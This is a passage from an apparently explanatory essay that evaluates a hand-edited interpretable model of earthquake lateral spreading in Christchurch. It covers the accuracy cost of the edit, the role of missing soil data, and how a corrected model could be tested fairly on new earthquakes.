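The edit changed the predictions for 165 of roughly 1,090 test sites. It corrected 56 errors and introduced 109, of which 78 were false alarms. False alarms rose from 6.9% to 12.2% of the test sites, while missed cases fell from 13.2% to 12.8%. Lowering the intercept could replace some false alarms with missed cases, but it would not change how the model ranks the sites, so the AUC would stay at 0.80.

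The 21 sites are too few to account for a loss this large. The test set would contain only four or five sites with such shallow groundwater, so nearly all the changed predictions must come from the rest of the edit. For instance, the original shaking curve was strongly negative above 0.51 g (about half the acceleration due to gravity), and the new one rises throughout. Levelling only the shallow end of the groundwater curve, as GAM Changer allows, would have changed very few predictions, but it would have left the other contradictions in place.

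Hsiao and colleagues call the 4–5% loss in accuracy acceptable. The loss looks more serious when measured by AUC, because the model lost about a fifth of its advantage over guessing. AUC fell by 9% in relative terms, about the same as the average for Koklev's deliberately reversed constraints. The comparison is loose, because Koklev's models could readjust after the change and predicted something quite different. Still, a loss of that size is a good reason to ask whether the data contain something missing from the expectation.

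### Right for the wrong reason

The team examined site 2639 in detail. It is 90 metres from the river and the shaking there reached 0.52 g, but the ground did not spread. The original model predicted this correctly, mainly because the interaction between river distance and shaking subtracted 3.7 from the score. In the edited model, the same term adds 3.2, and the prediction is wrong. This change of 6.9 multiplies the predicted odds of spreading by about 1,000.

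Hsiao and colleagues prefer the edited model's explanation, because strong shaking beside a river should make spreading more likely. They suggest that soil type or another missing factor protected the site, and that the original model used the available features to compensate for the missing one. If so, the original could fail badly elsewhere. It might even fail in Christchurch if another earthquake shook different parts of the city most strongly, because it would predict a lower risk from strong shaking even where the soil offers no protection.

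This is a reasonable argument for physical consistency, especially if engineers plan to use the model for future earthquakes. A model that fits one earthquake by treating dangerous conditions as safe is hard to defend, and an engineer can at least understand the edited model's false alarms. The team also argues that the EBM's transparency let them see and correct the problem.

But the same argument shows that the edit doesn't fix the cause. The edited model still has no information about soil, so it would probably raise the same false alarm at site 2639 in the next earthquake. The edit also makes the missing information harder to notice. An engineer who saw the original groundwater curve would ask why shallow water looked protective, and might think of soil, but would have no reason to question the edited curve, which looks sensible.

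Adding soil data would be a better remedy, and the team had already used such data. In *Explainable AI models for predicting liquefaction-induced lateral spreading*, Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2024) trained a boosted-tree model on data from the same earthquake. The data included soil measurements from cone penetration tests, in which engineers push an instrumented cone into the ground, and these measurements were important for the model's predictions. Soil data might not remove every contradiction. The 2026 paper mentions that the earlier work also produced a model in which stronger shaking lowered the risk, but it doesn't say whether that model included soil measurements. The next step is to add the measurements to the EBM, refit it and see whether the groundwater and shaking curves change direction. If soil data aren't available for every site, an edit can be a temporary measure, provided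 that the documentation keeps the original curves and the suspected cause.

### Testing a corrected model

Hsiao and colleagues report that, after the edit, the contributions of shaking rise steadily with its strength and the physically understood features have become more important. Neither finding is evidence that the edit was right, because they chose a curve that can only rise and put the same curve into the interaction terms. The plots would have looked just as consistent if the researchers had been wrong about the physics. As with any constraint, a correct effect and a wrong one would both pass the check every time, so in the earlier calculation passing leaves the odds unchanged.

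Testing on the Christchurch sites can show how much accuracy the edit loses, but not whether the edit was justified. The test sites come from the same earthquake and the same ground as the training sites, so any local coincidence the original model has learned also raises its test accuracy.

A fair test needs data in which the suspected cause is different or measured. For lateral spreading, that could be another earthquake in a region with different soils. The team would fix both models and their classification thresholds in advance, then compare them at the sites where their predictions differ. Suppose the original model gives each of 20 independent sites a 20% chance of spreading and the edited model gives each a 60% chance. The original then predicts about 4 cases and the edited model about 12. Eight or more cases would be unlikely under the original (3%), and seven or fewer would be unlikely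 under the edited model (2%). For the sites to be independent, they would have to be far enough apart that they don't all share the same patch of soil.

If the edited model did better than the original in this test on several new earthquakes, that would suggest it lost accuracy in Christchurch because the edit removed a coincidental local pattern. If it did worse, the team would have to reconsider the expected directions, the form of the edit, or the decision to leave soil out. Adding soil measurements to the test would help distinguish these explanations.

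The equivalent for medical models is to follow patients in the setting where doctors will use the predictions. The GAM Changer team planned to do this with the edited sepsis model in a large hospital. Such a study has to record treatment as well as outcomes, because doctors who act on a correct warning may prevent the predicted harm, and the warning then looks like a false alarm.
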